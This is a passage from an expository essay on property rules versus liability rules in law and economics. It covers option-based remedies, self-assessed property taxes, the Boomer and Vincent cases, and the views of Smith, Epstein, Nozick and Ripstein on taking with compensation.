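- If the neighbour has the option, the neighbour pays to stop the pollution when the harm is above $50. The pollution continues in the other half of cases, with an average gain of $50 and an average harm of $25, so the expected net gain is $12.50.

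A court that knew both figures could do only slightly better, at about $12.70. The court was already nearly right about the polluter, so it gains little by letting the polluter decide.

Which party should hold the option doesn't depend on which has more at stake on average. Suppose the polluter's gain lies between $20 and $40 instead. If the polluter has the option at a price of $50, the average harm, it never pays and never pollutes, so the net gain is zero. If the neighbour can stop the pollution for $30, the average gain, the pollution continues whenever the harm is below $30, and the expected net gain is $4.50. Ayres and Goldbart use this reasoning to criticise the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law under which courts are to weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. A court that followed this approach here would give the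 entitlement to the neighbour, whose average stake is higher. If it then protected the entitlement with ordinary damages, the polluter would have the choice, even though the court could have predicted its decision.

The answer may change with many neighbours. If there are 100 instead of one, and each independently suffers a harm of between $0 and $1, the total still averages $50 but is usually within about $3 of that, because high and low losses largely cancel out. With gains of $40 to $60, the polluter's option still yields $2.50, while the neighbours' option yields only about $1.15, even if they can act together. Here, Krier and Schwab's principle and Ayres and Goldbart's both favour the polluter. The two principles can conflict when the losses all depend on the same unknown fact, such as how dangerous the dust is, because the losses then rise and fall together.

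Sometimes neither party should decide alone. Suppose the polluter's gain lies between $0 and $60 and the neighbour's harm between $40 and $100. The polluter will never pay the average harm of $70, and the neighbour will always pay the average gain of $30 to stop the smoke, so no pollution occurs under either option. Yet in a few cases the gain is larger than the harm. Ayres and Goldbart propose "dual chooser" rules for this. If the court sets a price of $50 and allows the smoke only when the polluter agrees to pay it and the neighbour agrees to accept it, the expected net gain is about 28 cents, out of a possible 37 cents.

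### The same smoke, different payments

A put and a call can produce the same amount of pollution but leave different people richer. In the example with gains of $40 to $60, the neighbour could have a call under Rule Four or a put under Rule Six. A neighbour who would suffer $70 of harm will pay $50 to stop the smoke under Rule Four and will refuse to accept the smoke for $50 under Rule Six, so the air is clean under both rules. A neighbour who would suffer $30 will put up with the smoke under either rule.

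The next table shows each party's average gain or loss compared with clean air and no payments. The middle row shows a compromise that Ayres and Goldbart call "Pay or be Paid".

| Rule | If the smoke stops | If it continues | Neighbour's average result | Polluter's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four (call) | Neighbour pays $50 | No payment | −$37.50 | +$50.00 |
| Pay or be Paid | Neighbour pays $25 | Neighbour receives $25 | −$12.50 | +$25.00 |
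| Six (put) | No payment | Neighbour receives $50 | +$12.50 | $0.00 |

The two results in each row add up to $12.50. The neighbour chooses based on the $50 difference between stopping the smoke and letting it continue, which is the same in every row. A put is therefore a call plus a fixed payment made whatever the chooser does. The same is true of the polluter's two options, Rules Two and Five.

Ayres and Goldbart conclude that a court can decide separately who should choose and who should be better off. If the judges in *Boomer* had wanted to be more generous to the neighbours, they could have raised the damages, but at the risk of stopping dust that was worth its cost. Ayres and Goldbart would instead have a company choose between, say, paying $1.2 million to pollute and paying $200,000 to stop. The extra cost of polluting is still $1 million, so the company has the same incentives as before.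 (A judge would still need some legal ground for charging a company that has stopped polluting.)

*Optional Law in Property* disputes the value of puts in property law. It argues that calls make better use of private information and that the comparison with financial options is best avoided. In Ayres and Goldbart's model, however, giving a party a put always leads to the same allocation as giving that party a call at the same price. Any advantage of calls must therefore come from something the model leaves out.

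### Why strangers cannot be made to buy

A put requires someone who can be made to pay. The law gives many people calls against strangers, since any driver may injure any pedestrian and pay damages, but it almost never gives anyone a put against everyone else. Smith (2004), in *Property and Property Rules*, explains this by the cost of information. People can avoid paying under a call by not taking anything, so someone who never drives never owes damages for a car accident. If holders had puts against everyone, anyone might have to pay for something they had never thought about. People would have to keep track of what strangers owned or live with the uncertainty, and nobody would gain anything in return.

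Smith observes that in the few cases where the law allows puts, the forced buyer already has some relationship with the holder, usually because of something the buyer did. The thief took the watch, the tenant stayed in the flat and the neighbour built the wall. Smith also notes that the duties people owe to everyone are duties to leave others alone, not duties to buy.

A put against the world would also encourage people to start harmful activities in order to be paid to stop. Krier and Schwab's put for the polluter carries some of this risk even though it applies only to the parties in a lawsuit. If feedlot owners expect courts to award the put, they have a reason to open beside a town. The risk is smaller if courts reserve the put for businesses that were there first, as in *Spur*.

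### Letting holders name the price

All these options depend on a court that can estimate an average value. Another approach is to have holders state a price at which others may buy. In *Revealing Options* (2005), Lee Anne Fennell called this an "entitlement subject to a self-made option". The holder writes the call option, so nobody can take the entitlement for less than the holder's price. But if naming a high price costs nothing, a holder can name an enormous one, which turns the liability rule back into a property rule.

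A tax on the stated price is the best-known remedy. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed it in the 1960s for Latin America, where landowners were understating the value of their property to reduce their taxes. Each owner would declare a value, pay tax on it and have to sell to a buyer who met the terms. An owner who declared too much would pay extra tax, and one who declared too little might have to sell for less than the property was worth to them. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl later proposed a similar system for private property in general.

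Suppose an owner values a property at $60, and each year one possible buyer arrives, whose value for it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Without a tax, the owner does best to ask $80, which gives a one-in-five chance of a $20 profit. A buyer who would pay $70 then doesn't get the property, although a sale would have benefited both sides. Now add a tax of 40% of the declared price, which the owner pays whether or not a buyer comes. At a price of $60, the chance of a sale is also 40%, so asking for one more dollar brings in about 40 cents on average and costs 40 cents in tax. The owner therefore does best to declare $60, the true value.

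The tax rate has to be this high only because buyers are so common in the example. If buyers rarely appear, owners have less chance of profiting from an inflated price, and a lower tax is enough to discourage them from inflating it.

At Guidacres, such a tax would have given the town a price for every parcel before it planned the park. An owner who valued a parcel at $8,000 but declared $20,000, in case a rich buyer appeared, would have paid tax on the extra $12,000 every year. But declarations would have to stay in force for some time, or owners could raise them as soon as they heard about the park.

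No single tax rate leads every owner to declare their true value. With the same 40% tax and the same buyers, an owner who values the property at $20 would declare $40, and one who values it at $80 would declare only $70, because a buyer willing to pay $80 is too unlikely to justify the tax on the last $10. A buyer who values the property at $75 could then take it from the second owner, who values it more. The owners most attached to their property must therefore choose between a heavy tax and the risk of losing it for less than it is worth to them.

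The tax also discourages improvements. An owner who adds a room to a house must either pay tax on the extra value every year or leave it out of the declared price and risk having to sell the house at a price that excludes the room. Posner and Weyl would therefore set the rate below the level that makes owners declare honestly, and accept that many would declare somewhat too high a price.

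## The case for consent as the default

Most of the law still requires consent. People who cross someone else's land without permission usually can't avoid an injunction by offering to pay for the damage, and a court may also award punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to punish. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company moved a mobile home across private land after the owners had refused all its offers. The owners received only nominal damages, but Wisconsin's highest court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages.

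Most economists who write about the subject have come to prefer liability rules, while courts treat them as the exception, which Smith calls a puzzle. One explanation, which Smith credits to the legal scholar Carol Rose, is that theorists have generalised from accidents and contracts to property, where people need to plan and invest. *Optional Law in Property* makes the same complaint about the scholars who design options.

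### Why a fence is cheaper than a price

Smith's own explanation is that property rules require less information than liability rules. A field contains soil, water, perhaps minerals and room for a house, and no two fields have them in the same proportions. If strangers could use the field and pay, officials would have to put a price on each use. The law instead draws a line around the field and forbids strangers to cross it. Strangers need to know only which side of the line they are on, and a judge needs to know only whether they crossed it. The same line protects the crops, the drainage and uses that nobody has thought of yet.

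Smith calls this approach "exclusion". The alternative, "governance", sets rules for particular uses, such as how many cows each villager may graze on a common. Governance costs more but is worth it where the details matter, and Smith accepts that nuisance law needs some of it. Exclusion goes naturally with a property rule, because if people could cross the line and pay, a court would have to do the measuring that the line was supposed to avoid.

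Exclusion also leaves the search for new uses to the owner, who gains from good guesses and loses from bad ones. Suppose someone buys land because they think its rock formation will attract tourists in 20 years. Under a property rule, no court has to predict whether the tourists will come. If anyone else may take the land and pay damages, the owner must either persuade a court that they will or pay the taker to stay away. The court can't rely on either side, since the owner has a reason to exaggerate the land's prospects and the taker has a reason to play them down. Owners also have less reason to look for such land if they must share the gain with takers.

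Kaplow and Shavell reply that a court choosing between two property rules has to estimate both the holder's harm and the taker's gain, whereas a court setting damages needs to estimate only the harm. Smith answers that a rough comparison may need less information than a price. Sherwin (2010), in *The Truth About Property Rules*, describes this as the difference between ranking two values and measuring one. For example, a judge can be confident that a family values its kitchen more than a passing stranger does without knowing what it is worth to either. It is harder to rank a cement plant's gain against its neighbours' harm, so Smith's answer is less convincing for pollution than for trespass.

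Sherwin adds that a property rule makes people ask first only if they can tell in advance that a court will enforce it. Judges often have discretion over remedies, so she thinks rules this definite are rare and most of them protect property rights.

### Risk, uncertainty and averages

The case for charging average damages assumes that a court can find the average. Smith challenges this with a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Risk* means that people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If an asset has a 75% chance of being worth $100 and a 25% chance of being worth $40, its expected value is $85, and a court that always awards $85 will be right on average. *Uncertainty* means that people don't know the values, the probabilities or even what might happen.

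Under uncertainty, a court doesn't know which prices to average. It could compare the land with the rock formation to ordinary grazing land, to land with other odd rocks, or to established tourist sites, and each comparison would give a different price. To choose the right comparison, the court would already have to know how promising the rocks are. Insurers turn uncertainty into risk by collecting many cases, but this is expensive and works only if the cases are similar.

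One reply is that a court without better information should treat the possibilities as equally likely, because its estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. Smith objects that takers will respond to the court's errors. They can look for assets the court undervalues, and even make the harm look smaller than it is.

Knight himself came to see risk and uncertainty as the ends of a spectrum, which limits the objection. Valuing a dented car is close to the risk end for a court that has valued hundreds like it. Valuing an unusual asset is closer to the uncertainty end, as is valuing an asset whose worth depends mostly on its owner's plans for it.

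### Forced sales need a special reason

Epstein (1997), in *The Clear View of The Cathedral*, accepts Coase's point that the choice of rule would hardly matter if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, a legal system has to balance holdouts under property rules against underpayment under liability rules. Epstein thinks underpayment is usually the greater danger, although its size is an empirical question.

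In an ordinary market, a buyer who dislikes one seller's price can try another seller, so the power to take without asking adds little. Officials would also have to value whatever people took, and they would find it hard to count the whole loss. Epstein asks whether a firm should be able to remove another firm's key equipment at night and pay for it later, or whether anyone should be able to take a wedding ring for its market value.

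Epstein also finds an early preference for property rules in Roman law. A defendant who had someone else's property could keep it by paying its value, but the claimant named that value and could set it above the market price. No tax on the stated value discouraged the claimant from setting it high. Although the option to pay resembled a liability rule, its purpose was to get the property back to the claimant.

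Epstein would allow forced sales mainly in two situations. One is a *bilateral monopoly*, in which each side can deal only with the other. If a thing is worth $10 to the holder and $1,000 to the taker, any price from $11 to $999 would suit both, but they may waste much of the $990 gain arguing over the price, or fail to agree at all. The other is necessity, as in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), where a ship stayed at a dock during a storm and damaged the dock. A Minnesota court held that the shipowner had acted reasonably but still had to pay for the damage.

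Legislatures have usually added safeguards to forced sales. Smith describes American mill acts that let mill builders flood land upstream, sometimes for 150% of its market price. Some acts required official approval first, and others let the landowner argue in court that the mill was not in the public interest. In 1855, California let gold miners dig on farmland if they paid for the damage, but they first had to post a bond approved by a justice of the peace. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down five years later.

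Smith admits that there are two ways to read the Californian episode. Miners may have lobbied for a privilege that the court was right to remove, or the law may have been useful until people had a better idea of where the gold was. The history therefore doesn't prove that consent is the more efficient default. Epstein, too, concedes that his claim is empirical and can't be proved precisely. He relies on how many legal systems have reached the same judgement.

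Supporters of liability rules reply that courts that award too little can award more. Ayres and the legal scholar Jack Balkin suggest that the 150% in the mill acts may have been an estimate of what the land was worth to the average owner who had not sold. Such a premium could make damages correct on average, but that isn't enough if takers can choose what to take.

### How takers choose

If a grocer charges the same price for every orange in a bin, shoppers will squeeze the oranges and pick the juiciest. Smith takes this example from the economist Yoram Barzel. Fixed damages work the same way, because they put one price on a whole class of things.

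Suppose cars are worth between $5,000 and $15,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 10% less to takers. Takers can tell which cars are good but the court can't, so it fixes damages at the average of $10,000. Takers will pay this only for cars worth more than $10,000 to them, and therefore more than about $11,100 to their owners. They take 39% of the cars. On average, these cars are worth about $13,060 to their owners and $11,750 to the takers. After damages, the average taker gains $1,750 and the average owner loses about $3,060, so the average taking destroys about $1,310 of value.

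The court's figure is right for cars in general but too low for nearly every car that takers want. Suppose the court raises damages to $13,060, the average value of the cars taken so far. Takers will then choose only cars worth more than about $14,500 to their owners, and the owners will be underpaid again. The takings stop only when damages reach $13,500, the most that any car is worth to a taker, and by then the liability rule has become a property rule.

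This is partly why Kaplow and Shavell make an exception for possessions, which holders and takers tend to value for the same reasons.

Ayres and Goldbart, in *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, reply that Kaplow and Shavell compared property rules with badly designed liability rules. A court that knows how the two sides' values are related can choose a better price. Suppose instead that cars worth $5,000 to takers are worth $8,000 to their owners on average, and cars worth $15,000 to takers are worth $13,000 to their owners on average, with the owners' average rising steadily in between. Takers who value a car at more than $11,000 then value it more than its owner does on average. If takers' values are spread evenly over the range, damages of $11,000 produce an average net gain of $400 per car, whereas a ban produces none.

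To set the better price, the court must know how owners' values rise with takers' values, as well as the average loss. In the first example, every taker values the car less than its owner does, so even at that price a liability rule can at best deter every taking, as a property rule would.

### Taking things back

Kaplow and Shavell's other reason is that people can take possessions again and again. In Smith's example, damages are $50, and the thing is worth $75 to its holder and $60 to a taker. The taker pays $50 and takes it, the holder pays $50 and takes it back, and so on. The payments cancel out, but each taking requires effort. The holder could pay the taker to stay away, but other takers might then demand the same payment. Pollution rarely causes this problem, because neighbours can't take clean air back from a factory and few people are in a position to pollute it.

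Ayres and Balkin would solve the problem by raising the price with each taking, which turns the takings into an auction. Suppose the price rises by $10 each time. The taker pays $50, the holder pays $60 to get the thing back, and the taker, who values it at $60, won't pay $70. The thing stays with the holder, who values it more.

But the holder has lost $10 and has only what they started with, while the taker has made $10. Even someone with no use for the thing could make this profit if they were confident the holder would want it back. A simple auction like this gives the thing to the person who values it most, but it also rewards people for threatening to take it. Smith argues that liability rules create this risk of extortion even when there is only one possible taker, so he would apply property rules more widely than Kaplow and Shavell do.

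### Investment before the dispute

The choice of rule also affects decisions people make before any dispute arises. Bebchuk (2001), in *Property Rights and Liability Rules*, criticises analyses that take a factory and a resort as given and cover only how much pollution there should be. A fuller analysis would also cover what the owners chose to build.

Suppose the resort values clean air at $100, and spending $30 on gardens would raise that value to $170. The factory would gain $120 by polluting. The gardens are worth planting because clean air would then be worth $140 after their cost, more than the factory's $120 gain. Suppose also that the two sides always reach a deal and split the gain from it equally.

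- If the resort can get an injunction, it will plant the gardens. Without them it would sell its right to clean air for $110, and with them it keeps the clean air and comes out with $140.
- If the factory can pollute for damages of $100, the resort won't plant them. Without the gardens it receives $100. With them it has to pay the factory $45 not to pollute, which leaves only $95 after the cost of the gardens.

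The parties bargain perfectly in both cases, and the air would end up clean if the resort planted the gardens. But under the liability rule, the factory captures so much of the gain from the gardens that the resort doesn't plant them.

A property rule can cause the opposite mistake. If the factory would gain $300 from polluting, it will end up polluting whether or not the resort plants gardens, so the gardens would be wasted. Under a liability rule, the resort receives $100 either way and doesn't plant them. Under a property rule, it can sell its right to stop the pollution for $200 without the gardens or $235 with them, so it spends $30 on useless gardens to get a better price. This example shows that property rules are not generally superior once such earlier decisions count, and *Ex Ante Investments and Ex Post Externalities*, a companion paper to Bebchuk's article, concludes the same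 about liability rules.

Supporters of liability rules can again propose adjusting the damages. If the court sets them at what a sensibly planned resort would lose ($170 in the first case and $100 in the second), the resort makes the right choice both times. But the court then has to know what the resort could have built and whether it was worth building. Smith argues that owners are better placed to judge this, especially when nobody has yet proposed the best use.

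### What remains of the rule of thumb

Hylton uses "denormalization" for the losses that arise when people stop respecting property. Holders invest less, plan less far ahead and spend more on protection, while takers put more effort into taking. Once he counts these losses and the holder's subjective value, Hylton finds that most of Calabresi and Melamed's rule of thumb still holds despite the criticism of the 1990s.

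He distinguishes three situations:

- When transaction costs are low and the parties always reach a deal, the property rule is better, whatever the parties' values.
- When transaction costs are high and the parties can't bargain, the liability rule is better if some takers value the thing more than holders do. If no taker does, Hylton considers the two rules equivalent. (In the first car example they are equivalent only if damages are high enough to deter the takers.)
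- The intermediate case is the one already described, in which the parties can easily meet but often fail to agree, and either rule may be better.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a high transaction cost. Kaplow and Shavell treat two people who hide their values from each other as a case of low transaction costs, whereas Calabresi and Melamed had treated it as a case of high ones. The claim that property rules are best when transaction costs are low can therefore be true or false depending on the definition used.

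### Takers who don't think ahead

Repeated takings might not occur if each taking costs something, because a taker who expects the holder to take the thing back has no reason to start. Bar-Gill and Persico (2019), in *Bounded Rationality and the Theory of Property*, find that exchange under liability rules is generally efficient if everyone is perfectly rational, but not if people's reasoning has more realistic limits. They see these limits as a basic justification for property rules.

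Bar-Gill and Engel (2020), in *Property is Dummy Proof*, tested whether people look ahead. Their 224 participants, nearly all students, played against a computer, knowing that it would maximise its profit. The computer began with a token, and each side had 40 units of money. Either side could pay to take the token from the other, and whoever held it at the end received its value.

In the simplest version, each taking cost 40. A participant who took the token spent their entire 40, the computer spent its own 40 to take it back, and the participant finished with nothing. The participant could have kept the 40 by doing nothing. A lower cost allowed more rounds of taking but led to the same result.

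| Token's value (participant / computer) | Cost of taking (participant / computer) | Participants who took in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 80 | 40 / 40 | 69.0% |
| 100 / 80 | 20 / 20 | 65.5%, and 75.0% in a second group |
| 100 / 80 | 10 / 10 | 65.5% |
| 100 / 80 | 5 / 5 | 72.4% |
| 80 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 57.1% |
| 100 / 80 | 40 / 20 | 58.3% |
| 80 / 100 | 20 / 40 | 71.4% |

Taking was a mistake in every version except the last, where the participant could keep the token because the computer's costs were higher. When both sides had equal costs, 116 of 172 participants made this mistake. Bar-Gill and Engel had expected more mistakes when participants had to think further ahead, but did not find this. Most participants chose wrongly even when they needed to foresee only one move. Participants who solved all seven puzzles in a reasoning test were about 37 percentage points more likely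 to choose correctly than those who solved none.

Experience helped when another 117 participants played twice, the second time with all the amounts doubled and, in most groups, a different relative cost of taking. In one of the four groups, the share who left the token alone rose from under 30% to over 75%. In two of the others, it reached only 60%. Bar-Gill and Engel point out that such lessons are expensive because both sides lose money while the taker learns.

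The experiment is better evidence about weakly enforced property rights than about liability rules in general. The cost of taking went to no one, whereas damages go to the holder. Participants also had no chance to bargain, and some may have taken the token because taking was the only thing they could do. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) reports an earlier experiment on bargaining, in which property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

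## The objection that paying does not make a taking right

Most of the case for consent so far has rested on the practical problems of letting people take and pay. Courts misjudge values, takers pick whatever the court has priced too low, and holders invest less. Most of these problems would disappear if courts knew exactly what everything was worth to everyone. But one could still object that a taker who compensates the holder in full can wrong the holder, because it was the holder's decision whether to part with the thing.

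Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, start from a puzzle about *Spur*, where the court closed a feedlot at a developer's request and made the developer pay. In Calabresi and Melamed's framework, such an order protects the feedlot's entitlement. Yet people who have a right to something normally expect to control what happens to it, and a liability rule protects the value of what they hold while giving control of it to someone else. On what Coleman and Kraus call the classical liberal theory, a right is an area of protected control, so a right that others may override for a price makes no sense.

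### What a right contains

Coleman and Kraus deny both that a right always means control and that liability rules, in general, protect rights. In their view, calling something a right only marks it for special treatment, as an asterisk might. If Jones has a right to a watch, the law must still specify whether others need Jones's agreement to have it or may take it and pay. Property, liability and inalienability rules specify this, so they are part of the right's content.

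Whether the law requires consent is a separate question from how it enforces that requirement, which it might do with injunctions, damages or prison. No one can tell which rule to choose from the meaning of the word "right", because the choice depends on whether the law's purpose is welfare, liberty or something else.

An award of damages can be either a condition of taking or redress for a wrong. If it is a condition, a taker may either reach an agreement or take and pay, and a holder who has been paid in full has no complaint left. If it is redress, only agreement makes the transfer legitimate, and a taker who went ahead without it has still wronged the holder, even after paying.

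Coleman and Kraus find both kinds of payment in American law. When the Perini Corporation had to pay for damage that its careful blasting had done to a garage, the payment was plausibly a condition of being allowed to blast. But when a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, they think it would be ludicrous to treat the damages as the price of permission to do so. Economists tend to see only payments like Perini's, and philosophers only payments like the driver's.

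Markovits and Schwartz, in *Who Owns What*, agree that rights and remedies are linked, but they want courts to decide what the entitlement is before considering the remedy. Contracts show why, because the parties write the entitlement themselves. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $10,000 for a painting they value at $12,000, and a collector then offers the seller $15,000. If the buyer bought a right to the painting itself, the court should order the seller to deliver it. If the buyer bought only a right to what the painting is worth to them, the seller may sell to the collector and pay the buyer $2,000. Markovits and Schwartz would have the court read the contract to find out which right the buyer bought, rather than ask which remedy costs less, as Calabresi and Melamed would. They reason that if the law lets people write their own rights but then imposes a remedy, it takes back part of that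 freedom.

This advice helps less where there is no written agreement. The cement company in *Boomer* had no contract with its neighbours about dust, so a court had to decide what their right contained. For property, Markovits and Schwartz themselves turn to efficiency. Weak rights make it easier for things to reach the people who value them most, but strong rights encourage owners to invest. They favour the American rule that a theft victim can recover the goods even from an innocent buyer, but they reject the view that the law should always protect property with property rules. Deciding first what a right contains therefore doesn't by itself favour requiring consent.

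### Nozick on crossing the line and paying

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued for consent without relying on the meaning of the word "right". In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a line around each person and asks why the law should forbid anyone to cross it if they pay full compensation. He counts an act as forbidden if it carries a penalty on top of the compensation. Compensation is full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the line, assuming the victim takes reasonable steps to limit the loss.

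One of Nozick's answers concerns who gets the gains from an exchange. Suppose a film company would pay up to $900 to use a garden for a day, and the owner would accept $500. If they bargained, they might settle on $700. If the company can use the garden without asking and pay full compensation, it pays $500 and keeps the whole $400 gain. The owners at Guidacres did no better than this owner. Nozick has no theory of the fair price, but he sees no reason why every exchange should take place at the price that suits the buyer best. A court could award what the two sides would have agreed on, but he thinks the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

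This is an objection to the size of the payment. If the court awarded $700, the owner would share the gain, but the company would still not have asked first.

Nozick's other main answer concerns fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger announces that he may break that person's arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, the person will spend the month afraid. Under a system that allowed assault for a price, nobody would compensate the many people who were afraid but never attacked. Even an attacker who paid everyone his announcement had frightened would not compensate people who worried about announcements they hadn't heard. Nozick would therefore forbid assault even when the attacker pays in full.

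Nozick finds this fear puzzling, because people who expect full compensation expect to be no worse off. He thinks people fear the broken arm itself, whatever they think of the arm and the money together. He concedes that if people who grew up among random attacks learned to tolerate them, fear would not be a very deep reason for forbidding assault. The argument also does not cover every taking, since he says he would not spend a month in fear if he knew that someone might take his car and compensate him fully for the loss and inconvenience.

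Nozick then asks why the law should not forbid every crossing without consent. His answer is close to Calabresi and Melamed's. If the law punished accidental crossings, even careful people would live in fear of punishment. And when a taker can't identify the victim in advance, or could do so only by surveying the whole population, a ban would prevent acts that do much more good than harm.

Nozick therefore allows some acts that cause no fear if getting consent is impossible or very expensive. He won't allow them merely because bargaining costs slightly more than compensation, but he admits he has no precise principle for setting the limit. His approach to aircraft noise is close to rule two. He would let the flights continue if passengers gain more than the neighbours lose, and would have the airlines or airports pay for soundproofing and any remaining fall in house prices.

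### The wrong of using someone else's means

Nozick mentions only in passing that a system of paid crossings uses people as means. Two legal philosophers at the University of Toronto, Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein, build a theory of private law on a related idea from Immanuel Kant. Ripstein (2007), in *As if it had never happened*, describes a right to one's body and property as an entitlement to choose how certain means are used. On this view, people who cut across a lawn without permission wrong its owner even if they do no damage. A shop that lures away a rival's customers harms the rival but does not wrong it, because the rival never had a right to the customers.

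On this account, a forced sale between private people is wrong at any price, because it uses the holder's means for the taker's purposes. Paying damages doesn't change this. The holder still has the right after the wrong, and damages restore, as far as money can, the means to which the holder is still entitled. In Ripstein's words, the remedy serves "to repair the damage, not to license it". If damages did license the injury, injuring people and paying them would be just as good as leaving them alone.

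Ripstein also presses an objection he credits to Weinrib and Coleman. If the purpose of damages is to make drivers careful, it isn't clear why the money should go to the person they hit, or why it should equal that person's loss. A fine of the right size would also make them careful. Economists can answer that victims know about the harm and need a reason to sue. Ripstein (2011), in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, replies that this treats as a coincidence the basic structure of a lawsuit, in which a court orders one person to pay another because the first has wronged the second. Ayres and Goldbart's proposal to charge a company even if it stops polluting shows how far an economic analysis can separate payment from wrongdoing.

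### Accidents nobody could bargain over

Calabresi and Melamed's best example of a liability rule was the motor accident, because drivers can't buy consent from everyone they might hit. Ripstein can explain the same law without saying that drivers buy a right to injure people. In his view, people have rights against injuries that others cause in particular ways, such as by carelessness, but no general right against harm. A careless driver who injures someone has therefore done wrong and pays to repair it. A driver who took proper care may have done no wrong, so the victim may get nothing, even if their injuries are just as bad.

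Risk is a harder problem for Nozick. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is difficult to say how small a chance of serious harm must be before imposing it does not. Sobel argues in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* that such strict rights would rule out mildly toxic pollution and even planes flying overhead, and that the most sophisticated attempts to avoid this result have serious flaws.

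The legal scholar Charles Fried proposes that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because everyone gains the same freedom. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk has received no comparable benefit. Handfield argues in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that even Nozick's theory may allow a state to stop accident victims from suing negligent drivers, if it offers them the right compensation. So a strict theory of rights can still allow official prices where people can't avoid putting one another at risk.

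### The dock and the cabin

Emergencies are a harder test, because the taker acts deliberately and seems justified. The usual legal example is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the damaged-dock case that Epstein treats as an exception to the need for consent. *Necessity and Restitution* (2002) gives the facts. In November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was at Vincent's dock to unload when a violent storm began. No tug would come, and casting off was too dangerous. The crew replaced the ropes as they frayed, and the waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock.

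The judges made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock, even though this was prudent. According to the study site Casebriefs, the dissent's view was that this was a contract case and that the dock owner had accepted such risks by doing business with the ship.

Coleman and Kraus find it plausible that the payment was a condition of using the dock. That reading is awkward for a Kantian, because if keeping the ship there was wrong, the crew should apparently have cast off into the storm, and if it wasn't, there seems to be no wrong for damages to repair.

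Weinrib's answer depends on what Kant called *public right*, the demands of a public legal system that has to fit everyone's rights together. These demands can narrow the effect of the dock owner's right during a storm without changing the right itself. In *Private Right and Public Right*, Steel argues that Weinrib doesn't draw the boundary between private and public right in quite the right place, using necessity as one of two examples.

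The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) handles such cases more simply in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. He imagines a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin through a window, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks this is clearly justified, but also that the hiker owes the owner compensation and that gratitude and regret would be appropriate. To explain how all this can be true, he borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right, which is acting against it, and *violating* a right, which is acting against it wrongly. In these terms, the hiker has infringed the owner's right without violating it.

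One could say instead that the owner's right never covered emergencies, so the hiker did not infringe it. Feinberg replies that the hiker would then have no duty to pay, although the owner might deserve sympathy or charity.

Coleman and Kraus deny that the duty to pay proves the hiker infringed a right. If the owner's right is to receive either a request or a payment, the hiker who pays has fully respected it. Feinberg can still cite the hiker's gratitude and regret as evidence, since customers don't usually feel either when they pay a bill. But a hiker who has just survived a blizzard might feel grateful whichever theory of rights is correct.

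The cabin case shows that a holder's veto has limits, but not that people may generally choose between asking and paying, because the owner was away and the hiker might have died. A theory that requires consent can allow an exception for such a case, and a theory based on transaction costs gives the same result because the hiker couldn't bargain with anyone. The two theories give different results when a taker could easily have asked, chose not to, and paid in full.

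### Can full payment answer the objection?

Richard Posner argues that a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off has everyone's consent. Coleman and Kraus point out that this includes cases where one person harms another and then makes up the loss. Posner's argument therefore suggests that a holder who accepts damages consents to the taking, only later than under a property rule.

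They reply that if accepting compensation counted as consent, victims could refuse consent only by refusing the money. A pedestrian who demanded damages because a driver had wronged them would, by accepting the money, agree to being hit. From an economist's point of view, the argument would also excuse too much, since a victim can accept compensation for a wasteful taking as easily as for a useful one.

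Most economists don't need this argument, because they can treat a right as a guarantee of a certain level of welfare, which full payment provides. Coleman and Kraus test this view with a reckless driver who pays the injured pedestrian in full. Recklessness is inefficient by definition, so economists want to condemn it. But if the pedestrian's right was only to a level of welfare, the driver has respected it. To say the driver acted against the pedestrian's right, economists have to accept that some rights guarantee more than welfare. They can do so without abandoning efficiency, because giving people control may be the best way to promote welfare.

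An economist could also include the holder's dislike of being overruled in the compensation. Suppose the garden's owner would want $500 for the disruption and another $200 for not being asked. A payment of $700 would leave the owner as well off as before. Coleman and Kraus anticipate this too. Money can match what control is worth to the owner, but somebody else still chose what happened in the garden. Neither side can refute the other here, because they disagree about whether control matters apart from its effect on people's welfare.

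Another reply is that talk of crossing a line assumes people know where the line is. Michael Krauss's *Property Rules v. Liability Rules* (1998) illustrates this with a 1914 case in which sparks from a railway burned crops that a landowner had stacked near the track. The railway had been negligent, but it blamed the owner for putting the crops there. Most of the Supreme Court held that the owner could not be negligent merely by using their own land. Justice Holmes thought the owner might lose the claim if stacking the crops there had reduced the combined output of the land and the railway. Like Coase, he thought either side might count as the cause of the loss.

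This reply is stronger for smoke, noise and sparks than for a garden or a wedding ring, where everyone knows who the owner is. Krauss himself thinks corrective justice and people's attachment to their rights might favour property rules where neither rule is clearly more efficient.

Economists can also try to explain the moral intuition. David Friedman, in *My Response to Bork and Landsburg*, uses the distinction between property and liability rules to explain why the law, and many people's sense of right and wrong, treat apparently similar cases differently. But if people object to taking without consent because the habit of asking first usually works well, their objection should weaken wherever asking works badly, while Kantians would say the taking is just as wrong there.

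### Asking, apologising and punishing

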